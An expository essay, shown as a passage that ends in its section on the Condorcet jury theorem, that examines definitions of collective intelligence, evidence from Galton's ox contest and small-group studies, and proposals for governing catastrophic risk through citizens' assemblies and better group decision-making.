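# Collective intelligence as a basis for governing catastrophic risk: definitions and evidence

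## What collective intelligence and catastrophic risk mean

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group to solve problems or make judgements by combining its members' information and skills. Juries, research teams and electorates all rely on it. The phrase appears to date from the nineteenth century, when, according to *Key defining concepts* (Boucher, Hallin and colleagues, 2023), a doctor used it for the advancing state of medical knowledge and a political philosopher used it for popular sovereignty. Designers of early computer conferencing systems adopted it in the 1970s, and James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* popularised the idea in 2004. Psychologists, biologists, economists and computer scientists now study it but define it in several ways, so a finding that holds under one definition may not support a claim that uses another. This problem is especially serious when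 researchers propose collective intelligence as a defence against global catastrophes, because most of the findings come from puzzles, quizzes and guessing contests.

### Catastrophic risk and the work of governing it

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do serious harm on a global scale, up to and including human extinction. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) names nuclear war, pandemics, climate disasters that cause large-scale crop failure, and powerful artificial intelligence that does not share human values. Scholars reserve the term "existential risk" for events that could lead to extinction.

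Governing such a risk involves four tasks: noticing the threat, estimating how likely and harmful it is, choosing a response, and carrying it out. In a pandemic, a few clinicians may notice an unfamiliar illness, and epidemiologists may estimate how fast it spreads. Governments then choose among measures such as travel limits and mass testing. Carrying out these measures depends on laboratories, neighbouring states that may not cooperate, and millions of people who have to change how they live. The same tasks recur whether the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, limit the damage while it unfolds, or survive and rebuild afterwards.

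The tasks differ in kind. The number of people a virus will infect has a true value, so an observer can in principle score a group's estimate of it. Choosing between measures also depends on whose losses count for how much, and carrying out the chosen one depends on people's willingness to make sacrifices. Forecasts of rare events are also harder to check. A team that forecasts tomorrow's rain learns by tomorrow night how well it did. Global catastrophes, as Yang and Sandberg point out, are often unprecedented or belong to domains with very little data, so a panel that puts the chance of nuclear war this decade at 2 percent may never learn whether its estimate was good.

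### Four definitions of collective intelligence

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. The idea came from research on individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise that tendency as general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues had groups of two to five people solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the rest, so the researchers inferred a single underlying factor, the c factor, though other psychologists dispute that it exists.

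In the interview *Collective Intelligence*, Malone (2012), a co-author of the study, explained the choice of definition by comparing groups with individuals. The most intelligent person, he said, is the one who picks up new things quickly and need not be the best at any specific task. By that standard, a surgical team that excels only at heart transplants has little collective intelligence. In the handbook chapter *Collective Intelligence*, Malone and Woolley (2020) allowed that groups can have specialised as well as general collective intelligence, so such a team could have the specialised kind.

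Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas (2009) define collective intelligence much more loosely, as groups of individuals "doing things collectively that seem intelligent". Their paper, *Harnessing Crowds*, gathered nearly 250 examples of online collective work, including Wikipedia and the Linux operating system. Families, companies, countries and armies also fit the definition, at least some of the time. In *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, Malone and Bernstein explain that the actors may be people, organisations or computer programs, and that the intelligence may consist of perception, learning, judgement or problem solving. Since the definition requires only that the actions "seem" intelligent, an observer has to judge whether they are and decide which problems matter. Groups can also fail, and Malone considers collective stupidity just as possible as collective intelligence.

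Social psychologists who study small groups have long used a stricter test, which compares the group with its own members. In 1964, Collins and Guetzkow introduced the term "assembly bonus effect" for a group performance that exceeds what the members could have achieved separately. Researchers now call this synergy. In *Collective intelligence in teams*, Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022) distinguish weak synergy, where a group does better than its average member, from strong synergy, where it does better than its best member.

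Strong synergy is hard to get. *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality*, a simulation study, cites earlier research finding that groups are often less rational than their most rational member. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, Meslec (2014) asked 333 students to rank 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. In the full-length version of the study, the 79 groups beat their average member by a mean of 9.80 points and their best member by a mean of 0.01 points. The best members averaged 51 points. The gap between groups and their best members varied widely (a standard deviation of 9.63 points), so some groups clearly outdid their best member while others fell well short.

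The result also depends on how researchers measure performance. Three people who can each answer five of ten questions, but largely different ones, might together answer eight. They would then beat their best member without answering any question that none of them could answer alone. Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported in 1989 that 215 of 222 student groups outscored their best member on course tests. Tindale and Larson examined the same data question by question in 1992 and found that the groups had pooled knowledge, but scored lower than if they had adopted every correct answer that at least one member already had.

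Complexity researchers, who study how large-scale order arises from many interacting parts, call a system collectively intelligent when it processes information scattered among its members and combines it effectively. Yang and Sandberg adopt this definition and illustrate it with animals. African buffalo choose a grazing ground by a kind of vote, in which each animal stands up and faces the direction it prefers. No single fish can sense how the water temperature changes across a wide area, but each fish adjusts its course to its neighbours, and the school as a whole turns as if it could. The brain forms a coherent picture from neurons that respond to different and sometimes conflicting stimuli. In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet comes to reflect what the traders jointly know about how likely the event is. The members of such a system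 need not be clever or know that they are solving a problem.

### One group under four definitions

Suppose three people each work alone on the same ten problems and solve 4, 5 and 9 of them, an average of 6. They then work on the ten problems together and solve 7.

| Definition | Used by | Verdict on the group that solves 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability across tasks | Woolley and colleagues | None possible, since one task cannot show a general ability |
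| Acting in ways that seem intelligent | Malone and colleagues | Depends on the observer and on how hard the problems are |
| Outperforming the members | Synergy researchers, such as Janssens and colleagues | Weak synergy (7 is more than 6) without strong synergy (7 is less than 9) |
| Processing distributed information well | Complexity researchers, and Yang and Sandberg | Poor, since the group lost at least two solutions that a member had |

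The last verdict holds because the group of three solved only seven problems, while its best member alone had solved nine. On at least two problems, then, someone had known the answer and the group did not use it.

Asking the best member alone would have produced the most correct answers, but this works only if one can tell in advance who the best member is. On a question about an unprecedented danger, there may be no past record to show it. Without such a record, picking one of the three at random yields 6 correct answers on average, so the group's 7 is an improvement. Weak synergy can therefore be worth having, even though it sounds like the lesser achievement.

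### Aggregation, independence and Galton's ox

In many groups, the members never meet, and someone collects and combines their judgements. The classic case is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the English statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). Visitors paid sixpence for a card on which to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, 787 of which were usable, and found that the median, or middle guess, was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was off by less than 1 percent.

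Aggregation is any rule that turns many individual judgements into one, such as a median, an average, a majority vote or a market price. Group accuracy is how close the resulting estimate is to the truth or, for a choice between options, how often the group chooses correctly.

Galton favoured the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the competitors would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low. A reader soon pointed out that the mean, the ordinary average, would have been closer. A century later Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found small copying errors. The true weight was 1,197 pounds and the median 1,208, an error of 11 pounds. The mean was 1,197 pounds, exactly right. The median and the mean of the same guesses therefore differed, but a single contest is not enough to determine which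 is better in general.

On the corrected figures, the crowd in the ox contest showed weak synergy but not strong synergy. About half of the individual guesses missed by 37 pounds or more, so the median was far better than a typical guess. But judging from Galton's table, roughly one competitor in ten came at least as close as the median. The mean only tied with the best individual guess, since one competitor had written exactly 1,197, as Wallis found in the worksheets. These figures don't support popular accounts in which the crowd outsmarted everyone in it.

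Averaging works because errors cancel. If one person guesses 40 pounds too high and another 30 pounds too low, their average is only 5 pounds off. This depends on the errors being independent, meaning that one person's error gives no clue to another's. Galton thought the conditions favourable, since the judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like" and the prizes rewarded only individual accuracy. Suppose a well-known butcher had stood beside the ox and declared it unusually heavy, and every competitor had added 50 pounds. The mean would have risen by 50 pounds, and adding another thousand competitors who had heard the same butcher would not have corrected it. Correlated errors are mistakes that members tend to make together, and they make a crowd less accurate. Researchers express this loss as an effective group size, the number of independent judges who would be as accurate as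 the actual group.

People can make correlated errors without speaking to each other. Farmers who learned to judge cattle at the same market may all use the same rule of thumb, which may be wrong for a particular breed. Galton noticed that the low guesses were further from the middle than the high ones. He suspected this was partly because the competitors used a small number of different methods, but he had no way to check. Separate cards prevent last-minute copying, but they provide little information about how people arrived at their guesses.

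Galton also did not know who was in his crowd. *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* (Perry-Coste, 1907), a letter to *Nature*, objected that the cards recorded the voice of experts, not of the people. Galton answered that about 800 competitors were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild. He conceded that he had no facts to test his inference, and suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation. The objection matters for any attempt to generalise from the ox, because butchers routinely see the dressed weight of cattle and can correct their judgement over the years, while nobody has comparable practice with engineered pandemics.

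### Diverse members, and members who talk

Variety among members can reduce correlated errors, but researchers use the word "diversity" for two things. Cognitive diversity means differences in members' knowledge, mental models or ways of solving problems. Demographic diversity means differences in attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The two may go together, for instance when people from different countries have lived through different kinds of disaster, but one can occur without the other. Six economists of six nationalities who trained in the same department may share a model and its blind spots. Two brothers, one a nurse and the other an engineer, may approach a failing hospital generator quite differently. Yang and Sandberg mean cognitive diversity when they list diversity among the conditions for good group performance.

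In laboratory studies, Woolley and colleagues found that groups with a larger share of women scored higher on general ability. Malone explains that this trend continued roughly in a straight line up to all-female groups, which have no diversity of sex. The finding is therefore not evidence for mixed groups, though a reader might take it that way. The researchers attributed most of the effect to individual members' social perceptiveness, the skill of reading other people's feelings, on which the women in their sample scored higher than the men.

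How members interact matters as much as who they are. In a pooled crowd, each person judges alone and someone else combines the judgments using a set rule. Janssens and colleagues give the example of several radiologists who assess a scan for breast cancer separately before anyone combines their verdicts. In an interacting group, members hear each other's reasons and respond to them. Malone and colleagues similarly distinguish independent contributions from those that depend on one another. Videos on YouTube are mostly separate works, whereas edits to a single Wikipedia article build on each other.

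Conversation, unlike averaging, lets people combine partial clues and lets a member who has misread the question find out. It also lets a confident mistake spread, which turns independent errors into correlated ones. Results from one setting therefore do not always apply to the other. Galton's contest involved no discussion, so it offers no evidence about committees. The c factor comes from small groups that worked together and has no bearing on the average of Galton's 787 cards. Many real bodies fall between the two settings. Traders in a prediction market, for example, do not debate, but they learn something about each other's beliefs from the price.

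### What the definitions leave out

Under each definition, a group can qualify as collectively intelligent and still be of little use against a catastrophe. Synergy is measured relative to how well the members do alone. Three people who solve 1, 1 and 2 of ten problems alone and 3 together have achieved strong synergy, even though they are still wrong about seven problems. A group that gets nine right by adopting the answers of its best member has achieved none. A government that wants to know whether a reactor will hold cares about the group's absolute accuracy. In the tests of general ability, the experimenters supplied the tasks and decided what counted as doing well, so the groups never had to identify a problem themselves.

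A larger omission is that the definitions do not require shared goals. In a laboratory team, everyone wants the group to score well. Galton's competitors were rivals, but this did no harm because an honest guess gave each person the best chance of a prize. Governments, by contrast, often have reason to conceal what they know. A state that reports an outbreak early may lose trade and tourism, and no aggregation rule can recover information that a member withholds or falsifies. The "seem intelligent" definition is especially permissive, and Malone and colleagues count countries and armies among their examples. Two countries that each run a well-organised nuclear weapons programme may both seem intelligent while together making everyone less safe.

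Yang and Sandberg are not quite consistent about whether collective intelligence requires common goals. They define it as processing distributed information effectively "in order to reach common goals", but later argue that it can also arise among individuals who want different outcomes, again using the example of fish. Each fish prefers its own direction, and the school still finds a good course. The comparison holds for disagreements that come from having different information. Fish differ mostly because they have sensed different things, and a fish that gives way to its neighbours keeps the protection of the school. Two states that dispute who should pay for a vaccine stockpile, however, may agree on every fact. Better aggregation of information can settle factual disagreements, but a conflict over costs requires bargaining, enforcement or compensation.

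Some definitions include the missing elements. Janssens and colleagues include "the achievement of joint objectives", and they observe that real teams often face problems without a single best answer and have to carry out their plan over time. The British social innovation expert Geoff Mulgan, quoted by Boucher and colleagues, defines collective intelligence as the capacity to make good decisions, including the choice of what to do and with whom. His definition covers choosing a response, but good decisions are much harder to measure than the weight of an ox.

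Even when a group has a common purpose and an accurate answer, somebody has to act on that answer. Malone and colleagues describe a prediction market inside Microsoft in which employees could bet on when a project would be finished. Within minutes of opening, the price implied a 1 percent chance of finishing on time. The managers had believed the project was on schedule. They investigated and found problems that people elsewhere in the company already knew about, but the project still finished three months late. In this case the market covered the first two tasks of governing a risk, noticing and estimating it, and put the estimate in front of people with the authority to respond.

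## Proposals to govern catastrophic risk through collective intelligence

Authors who want to govern catastrophic risk through collective intelligence have two aims, which they often do not distinguish. They want groups to judge dangers more accurately, and they want the people who bear a risk to have a say in how it is governed. A citizens' panel could serve the second aim well even if it judged dangers no more accurately than a ministry, so evidence about the accuracy of groups matters much more to some proposals than to others.

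### Better groups as a general defence

Yang and Sandberg make the broadest case for accuracy. They observe that the outcome of many catastrophic risks, and perhaps all, depends on how well human groups perform. If this is true of all of them, improving group performance should give some protection against every danger, including those nobody has yet identified. Most researchers in the field study one danger at a time, which Yang and Sandberg compare to protecting a tightrope walker by trying to stop each gust of wind. They would rather give the walker a balancing pole, which makes a fall less likely whatever caused the wobble, and they call collective intelligence "infrastructure" in this sense.

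Group performance almost certainly matters to every risk, but different risks may call for different kinds of performance. Spotting a new disease early takes clinics that report freely and officials who listen to them. Preventing an accidental nuclear launch takes a few officers who follow strict procedures, and a talent for brainstorming would not help them much. The argument therefore needs something like a general ability that carries over from task to task, and for this Yang and Sandberg rely on the disputed c factor from small-group studies. They also don't estimate what improving collective intelligence would cost or how much it would reduce risk, so a reader can't tell whether it would be a better investment than measures against particular risks.

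### The limits of the "coordination problem" framing

Researchers on catastrophic risk who consider group behaviour usually call it a coordination problem. They model it with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for example, that two rival states are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each is safer with the weapon whatever the other does, so both build it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The tragedy of the commons extends the problem to many parties, such as fishing crews who each gain by catching more fish, until the stock collapses.

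Yang and Sandberg find this framing informative but too narrow, for two reasons. First, such models typically have a few players, or a few types of player, who follow fixed and explicit rules, whereas real societies have many kinds of actor, whose ways of dealing with one another are often unspoken and change over time. Chimpanzees cooperate flexibly in small groups, and ants cooperate in huge numbers in rigid roles, but only humans cooperate flexibly in huge numbers. Second, they think game theorists dwell on failure. The best result in the weapons example is that the two states avoid harming each other, whereas a scientific community can produce something that none of its members could make alone.

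The first complaint applies to the textbook examples more than to game theory as a whole, which includes models of large populations whose members change their strategies over time. The narrower framing also makes explicit the conflicts of interest that better information alone cannot settle. Yang and Sandberg call such conflicts a central issue and trust the right aggregation mechanism to turn them into a strength, but they do not describe a mechanism that would persuade either state to give up the weapon.

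### Prediction and adaptation

According to Yang and Sandberg, better group performance reduces risk in two ways. The first is prediction, which starts when somebody notices a danger. In their account, this is done by "committed minorities", small networks whose members hold to their view whatever others think. The geochemist Clair Patterson built such a network around lead pollution, and a group of atmospheric scientists did the same for the thinning of the ozone layer. Both networks persisted until scientific societies, and later international organisations, responded. Yang and Sandberg see people now working on asteroid impacts and AI safety as playing the same role.

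These examples come from minorities that turned out to be right, but campaigners against vaccines are also persistent, well connected and unmoved by majority opinion. In an experiment that Yang and Sandberg cite, a committed minority of about 25 percent could overturn a group's social convention, through a mechanism that does not favour true beliefs over false ones. Yang and Sandberg add that the wider community should amplify a warning only if the evidence becomes compelling, which leaves the hardest judgement to whoever assesses the evidence. The advice is also hard to reconcile with their view that influence within a group should be spread evenly.

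After someone has noticed a danger, others have to estimate how likely it is. Ways to combine their estimates include medians, prediction markets, and averages that give more weight to people with good track records. In one experiment, a prediction market forecast epidemic disease rates more accurately than an extrapolation of past trends did. Gambling laws, a shortage of traders, and people's reluctance to wait for distant payouts have held such markets back. Forecasting tournaments avoid the legal problem, but they have proved useful mainly on short- and medium-term questions.

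The second route is adaptation, which matters once a crisis has begun. People have to try many responses, spread the ones that work and learn quickly from the ones that fail. Yang and Sandberg argue that central authorities tend to do this slowly and with less information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, agencies relied on data sites such as Our World in Data while struggling to get usable figures from governments. Communities also store what they have learned from past disasters. In Japan, old stones remind coastal residents of the danger of tsunamis. Insurers can push builders towards safer ground by charging more on exposed land. Yang and Sandberg take the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage shared resources as their model of decentralised governance, and they propose treating safety as a shared resource.

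Adaptation works only if people survive their mistakes. Yang and Sandberg accept this, and they narrow their proposal considerably by conceding that top-down control may be more suitable when a severe catastrophe "needs to be avoided at all costs", and that societies usually build protective institutions after a disaster, which may be too late for the most serious risks. Trial and error is therefore least suitable for dangers that could end humanity. Ostrom's cases have a similar limit, because a government cannot easily see into another country's secret laboratory the way villagers can see whose cattle are on a shared pasture.

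Yang and Sandberg's most important concession is that most studies of collective intelligence concern routine work such as brainstorming or medical diagnosis. They call for research on whether the same factors improve urgent, high-stakes decisions that affect a vast population. Until researchers answer that question, the claim that groups with greater collective intelligence protect against catastrophe is a plausible hypothesis. Yang and Sandberg also accept that collective intelligence rarely arises without suitable incentives and platforms. Many companies reward individual output, and a few accounts dominate online networks.

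### Collective behaviour as a "crisis discipline"

Joseph Bak-Coleman and 16 co-authors focused on those online networks in *Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* (2021). They argue that people's habits of sharing information evolved in small bands of hunter-gatherers and now operate on networks that engineers have designed for profit. *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline'* (Hendrix, 2021) summarises the changes that worry them. The connected group has grown by eight orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between a band of 80 people and a world population of 8 billion. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors expect that growth alone to affect how accurately a group decides and how well it cooperates. The shape of networks has changed too. People once kept up with a few hundred others at most, whereas both extremists and people who feel out of place at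 home can now find like-minded people anywhere.

The other two changes concern the information itself. Digital messages arrive intact, whereas spoken stories degrade as they pass from person to person. Studies of fish schools suggest that noise and decay keep false alarms from spreading, and a perfectly copied rumour has no such check. Algorithms also now choose much of what people see, and their owners typically design them to maximise profit. Since companies already alter behaviour across the world in this way, Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that "there is no safe hands-off approach". In a statement from the Santa Fe Institute, where two of the co-authors worked, Bak-Coleman said that people had adopted this technology "without a theory of what will happen".

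Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore want the study of collective behaviour to become a crisis discipline, like medicine or conservation biology, in which researchers have to give advice before they fully understand the system. They call for social scientists, lawyers, economists and others to work together to inform regulators. They also want a Hippocratic oath for anyone who studies or intervenes in collective behaviour, including the staff of social media companies. Yang and Sandberg cite the paper in support of their own view, but its warning about scale counts against any simple belief that larger crowds are wiser.

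In *A debate over stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021), the biologist Deric Bownds reproduces the published dispute that followed. In one letter, Cheong and Jones share the alarm but reject the proposed remedy, a global coalition of experts. They call it "yet another pathology of scale" and compare it to founding a weather bureau while a hurricane is making landfall. They want people to reduce the scale of social life immediately and locally, and scientists to spread the message through their own contacts without waiting for permission.

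Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, asked whether any society had ever voluntarily reduced the scale of its social life by a large amount. They warned that sudden shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading failure. They also doubted that scientists speaking out together would achieve much, since scientists had been loud and united about basic public health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic but had failed to move political leaders and popular opinion.

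The reply argues persuasively against hastily restructuring social networks, but its pandemic example also counts against its own proposal. If leaders ignored advice based on centuries of knowledge, they may also ignore advice from a young science of online behaviour. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom add that academics should not engage in large-scale social engineering, and they leave the solution to a broader community of policymakers, technologists and ethicists. Their proposal would help people notice and estimate a danger, but it relies on others to choose and carry out a response.

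Conservation scientists have begun to question the model that Bak-Coleman and colleagues borrowed. *Beyond crisis and grief* argues that a permanent sense of crisis in conservation favours short-term fixes over deeper change and can leave people resigned. If the same happened in research on online networks, urgency would draw researchers away from the study of whole systems that the proposal calls for.

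### Diversity and democracy in the study of existential risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise similar doubts about the scholars who study catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) is a revision of a 2021 preprint they wrote while working at two of the field's main centres, in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of well-being, transhumanism, which values moving beyond the present human form, and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future can matter most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk reflects these views because it includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology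 would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree, although they admit that surveys on the subject are scarce. The definition matters because it influences which remedies look acceptable. A scholar who regards technological stagnation as a catastrophe has a strong reason not to recommend halting a dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the harm that a protective measure may itself cause. Their main example is a proposal by Bostrom for worlds in which a single person could build a weapon of mass destruction. Under this proposal, everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officers would watch the recordings. An authoritarian government could use such a system for other purposes.

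As part of their remedy, they want scholars to state their moral assumptions and to study the causes of extinction separately from why extinction would be bad. They also recommend methods from disaster research, which examines people's exposure, their vulnerability and the effects of the response as well as the hazard itself. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption in the wrong place could disable critical infrastructure and cause a cascade of failures. Analysts would see this danger only if they studied vulnerability too, because a ranking of hazards by size would put such an eruption far below a supervolcano.

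Cremer and Kemp also want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies that scholars recommend, and a wider pool of ordinary citizens to approve them. They give three reasons for this democratic approach. First, they consider humanity's future a communal project, so excluding anyone from decisions about it needs a compelling justification. Second, they argue that democratic groups judge better, citing the Hong-Page theorem on diverse problem solvers and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who extended it to politics. Third, they see democracy as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill a large share of them.

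Only the second reason depends on the accuracy of crowds, and it is the least secure. Cremer and Kemp expect democracies to make fewer mistakes "in the long run", but an average over many decisions can hide poor performance on the few that a society might not survive. As historical evidence for the fail-safe, they note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. But a famine is visible and its survivors vote at the next election, whereas an unlikely disaster puts no such pressure on a government beforehand. Cremer and Kemp also cite complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops as a sign that citizens do worry about danger. But caution can also cause harm, for instance if a country that rejects nuclear power burns more coal.

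### Consensus and neglected causes

Some critics accept that citizens should help to govern dangerous technologies but object to giving them control of research funds. A philanthropist may back ten projects that will each probably fail, in the hope that one succeeds well enough to make up for the other nine. A body that needs consensus would probably reject all ten. Neglected causes would fare even worse, because most people do not yet care about them. Patterson's campaign against lead might well have lost a vote in its early years. Critics also predict that a global assembly free to set its own priorities would spend less than today's donors do on engineered pandemics, AI safety and nuclear war.

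Defenders of the proposal answer that it leaves experts in place. In the chapter, Cremer and Kemp ask for democratic judgement of policy recommendations and do not suggest putting all charitable money to a vote. Defenders add that nobody should judge an assembly by how closely it copies present spending, since the dispute is about whether that spending is right. They also argue that people with a sound case for worrying about a neglected danger should be able to convince a random group that has time to hear it. A foundation could test this claim fairly cheaply by briefing such a group and comparing the group's priorities with those of the foundation's staff.

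A donor who funds the first study of an obscure danger puts few other people at risk, even if the study produces nothing useful, whereas a policy such as mass surveillance affects everyone. It therefore makes sense to let small groups explore but to require wider consent before anyone acts on what they find. This distinction is less clear when money also buys influence over policy, and Cremer and Kemp point out that think tanks already bring the advice of prominent existential risk scholars to the British government.

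### Democratic control and voters' mistakes

Kemp has since made a historical case for democracy that relies much less on the accuracy of groups. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is a history of the collapse of societies, including seemingly invincible civilisations that he calls "Goliaths". He presented its argument to first-year students at Stanford University on 21 April 2026. Stanford's report on the talk, *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, describes entrenched inequality as the feature these civilisations share. In this account, wealth turns into political power, rulers extract more and more from everyone else, and the weakened society collapses. Kemp argued that more equal societies are more likely to survive a crisis. He proposed that citizen juries, briefed by experts, should have a say in decisions that private companies now make about technologies such as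 AI.

On this account, democracy protects people by restraining a powerful few, and it would do so even if juries were no better than executives at estimating risk. Kemp's example is ancient Athens, where filling many public posts by lottery kept elites from accumulating power. But spreading power this way did not always lead to wise decisions. In 415 BC Athenian citizens voted to invade Sicily, and they lost much of their fleet and army. It is also uncertain how far the fall of ancient empires can guide the control of a technology that several rival states are developing at once. If a jury in one state decides against the technology, the others may continue developing it.

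In *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, the Czech philosopher and economist Petr Špecián examines dangers that arise from human activity, such as climate change and nuclear weapons. His main concern is voters' mistakes. He calls a procedure democratic if all members of a society can take part and their own preferences determine the outcome. His case for democracy starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no central office can collect it. Hayek used this point to argue for markets, but Špecián thinks well-functioning democracies can draw on the same knowledge.

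They can do so only if voters' errors are random and voters sincerely try to get the answer right, and Špecián doubts that either condition holds. People share biases, such as a tendency to believe whatever confirms their existing views, so their errors are correlated. They also have little reason to correct these errors, because a single vote almost never decides a national election. They can vote out of loyalty to their own side with almost no chance of changing the result. People can therefore be "both too irrational and too rational" for the wisdom of crowds to appear. This is a more serious problem for Cremer and Kemp than for Kemp's later argument, since a biased public can still restrain an abusive elite.

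Špecián reviews many proposed reforms. Under Landemore's "open democracy", citizens chosen by lot would replace elected representatives. Quadratic voting would let people express how strongly they feel. Each citizen receives a budget of credits, and the number of votes cast on an issue is the square root of the credits spent on it. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. This would help a minority that cares intensely about a neglected danger, but it would give the same help to one whose concern is mistaken. Špecián observes that most such reforms exist only as proposals, and that even the well-tested ones have made little difference to political outcomes.

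Špecián's own suggestion is "democracy's digital playground", a set of online worlds, like multiplayer games, in which people would try out different rules for collective decisions. Users could move freely between worlds, so good designs would attract members and bad ones would fail without doing much harm. Špecián presents the idea as preliminary and recognises that today's players are not a representative sample. Another difficulty is that such competition would reward rules that people enjoy living under from month to month, which could stay popular for years and still fail in the rare emergency when a society most needs them. Players can also leave a badly run world, which is not an option in a global catastrophe.

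### The Odyssean Process

The Odyssean Process is a proposed procedure for addressing complex problems, including catastrophic risks, in which experts and citizens have separate jobs. A panel of experts first scans the horizon for important trends and uncertainties. The white paper describing the process recommends structured methods for this, such as the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates privately before a facilitator combines the results. An assembly of about 100 randomly chosen citizens then works out which values matter and which solutions deserve attention.

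The two groups come together through a family of techniques called decision-making under deep uncertainty. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for options that do tolerably well in most of them, rather than the best policy for the most likely future. Dutch officials have used the approach to plan flood defences, where nobody knows how far the sea will rise. In the Odyssean Process, citizens help to set the criteria for success, and analysts use models to identify options that meet several criteria at once. The designers prefer citizens to deliberate by themselves before they hear from the experts, so that the horizon scan does not fix their priorities in advance. The assembly makes the final decision.

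One objection is that citizens' assemblies suit moral questions better than technical ones. The white paper's precedents include debates on abortion and gay rights, where people disagree mainly about values. Critics contrast these with town planning in Britain, where the public already has a large say. They argue that too little gets built because residents feel the drawbacks of a new building next door, while its benefits go to people who may not live there yet. Protection against catastrophe similarly imposes burdens now for the benefit of people elsewhere or later.

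The division of labour answers part of this objection. How likely a laboratory is to leak a virus is a technical question, but how much of that risk to accept for better vaccines is a moral one, and the procedure gives each question to a suitable group. Random selection also avoids one fault of planning consultations, which mostly attract people with a personal stake. But a national assembly still has their other fault, because it includes no foreigners or members of future generations.

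Citizens may also be unable to check the experts' models. Whoever builds a model decides which futures to include, and a biased choice could settle the outcome before the assembly meets. The designers reply that an education phase would teach participants what the models can and cannot show. As a stronger safeguard, critics have suggested that several independent teams each supply a model. That would take longer, and critics already point out that governments often consult badly because they are in a hurry. The Odyssean Process is therefore better suited to preparing for a pandemic than to running the response in its first week.

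### Four premises

Each proposal depends on a different combination of four premises. The first is that larger groups judge better, and the second is that diversity helps. The third is that results from the settings researchers have studied also hold for rare events. The fourth is that people with conflicting interests can reconcile them well enough to act.

| Proposal | Larger groups judge better | Diversity helps | Results transfer to rare events | Conflicting interests can be reconciled |
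|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Sandberg: improve group performance in general | Needed only in part, since markets require many traders but interaction matters more than numbers | Needed, in knowledge and mental models | Needed, and they ask for research on it | Needed, through a suitable aggregation mechanism |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues: a crisis discipline | Not needed, since they fear the effects of scale | Needed among the academic disciplines involved | Needed, from animal groups and small human groups to billions of people online | Needed, since companies that profit from attention must change or accept regulation |
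| Cremer and Kemp: diverse methods and citizens' assemblies | Needed for the claim that the many out-judge a few experts | Needed, and central to the claim about accuracy | Needed for accuracy, but not for the claim that people should have a say | Needed in part, since the losers of a vote must accept it |
| Kemp, *Goliath's Curse*: democratic control of technology | Not needed if wider control restrains elites | Hardly needed | Needed, from the collapse of past societies to new technologies | Needed, since elites must give up power and rival states must follow |
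| Špecián: experiments with democratic rules | Needed, on condition that errors are random and voters sincere | Needed, since knowledge is scattered | Needed, from online worlds to real emergencies | Needed in part, since the minority must give way to the majority |
| Odyssean Process: expert judgement with an assembly | Not needed, since about 100 citizens take part | Needed among both experts and citizens | Needed, from social questions and flood planning to global catastrophes | Needed, since it seeks options that satisfy several criteria at once |

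## Mathematical models of group size

The mathematical basis for the belief that larger groups judge better dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Researchers have since changed his assumptions one at a time, and under some of these changes a group of seven is more accurate than a group of a thousand. We can use such models to work out what would have to be true of a group for extra members to help, but not to determine how real groups behave.

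### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, that voters' errors are independent, and that the majority decides. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

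Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right in three different ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly better than one voter alone. This probability rises to 0.753 with 11 voters and 0.979 with 101, because the share of correct votes tends to be closer to 60 percent in a larger group and so is less likely to fall below half.

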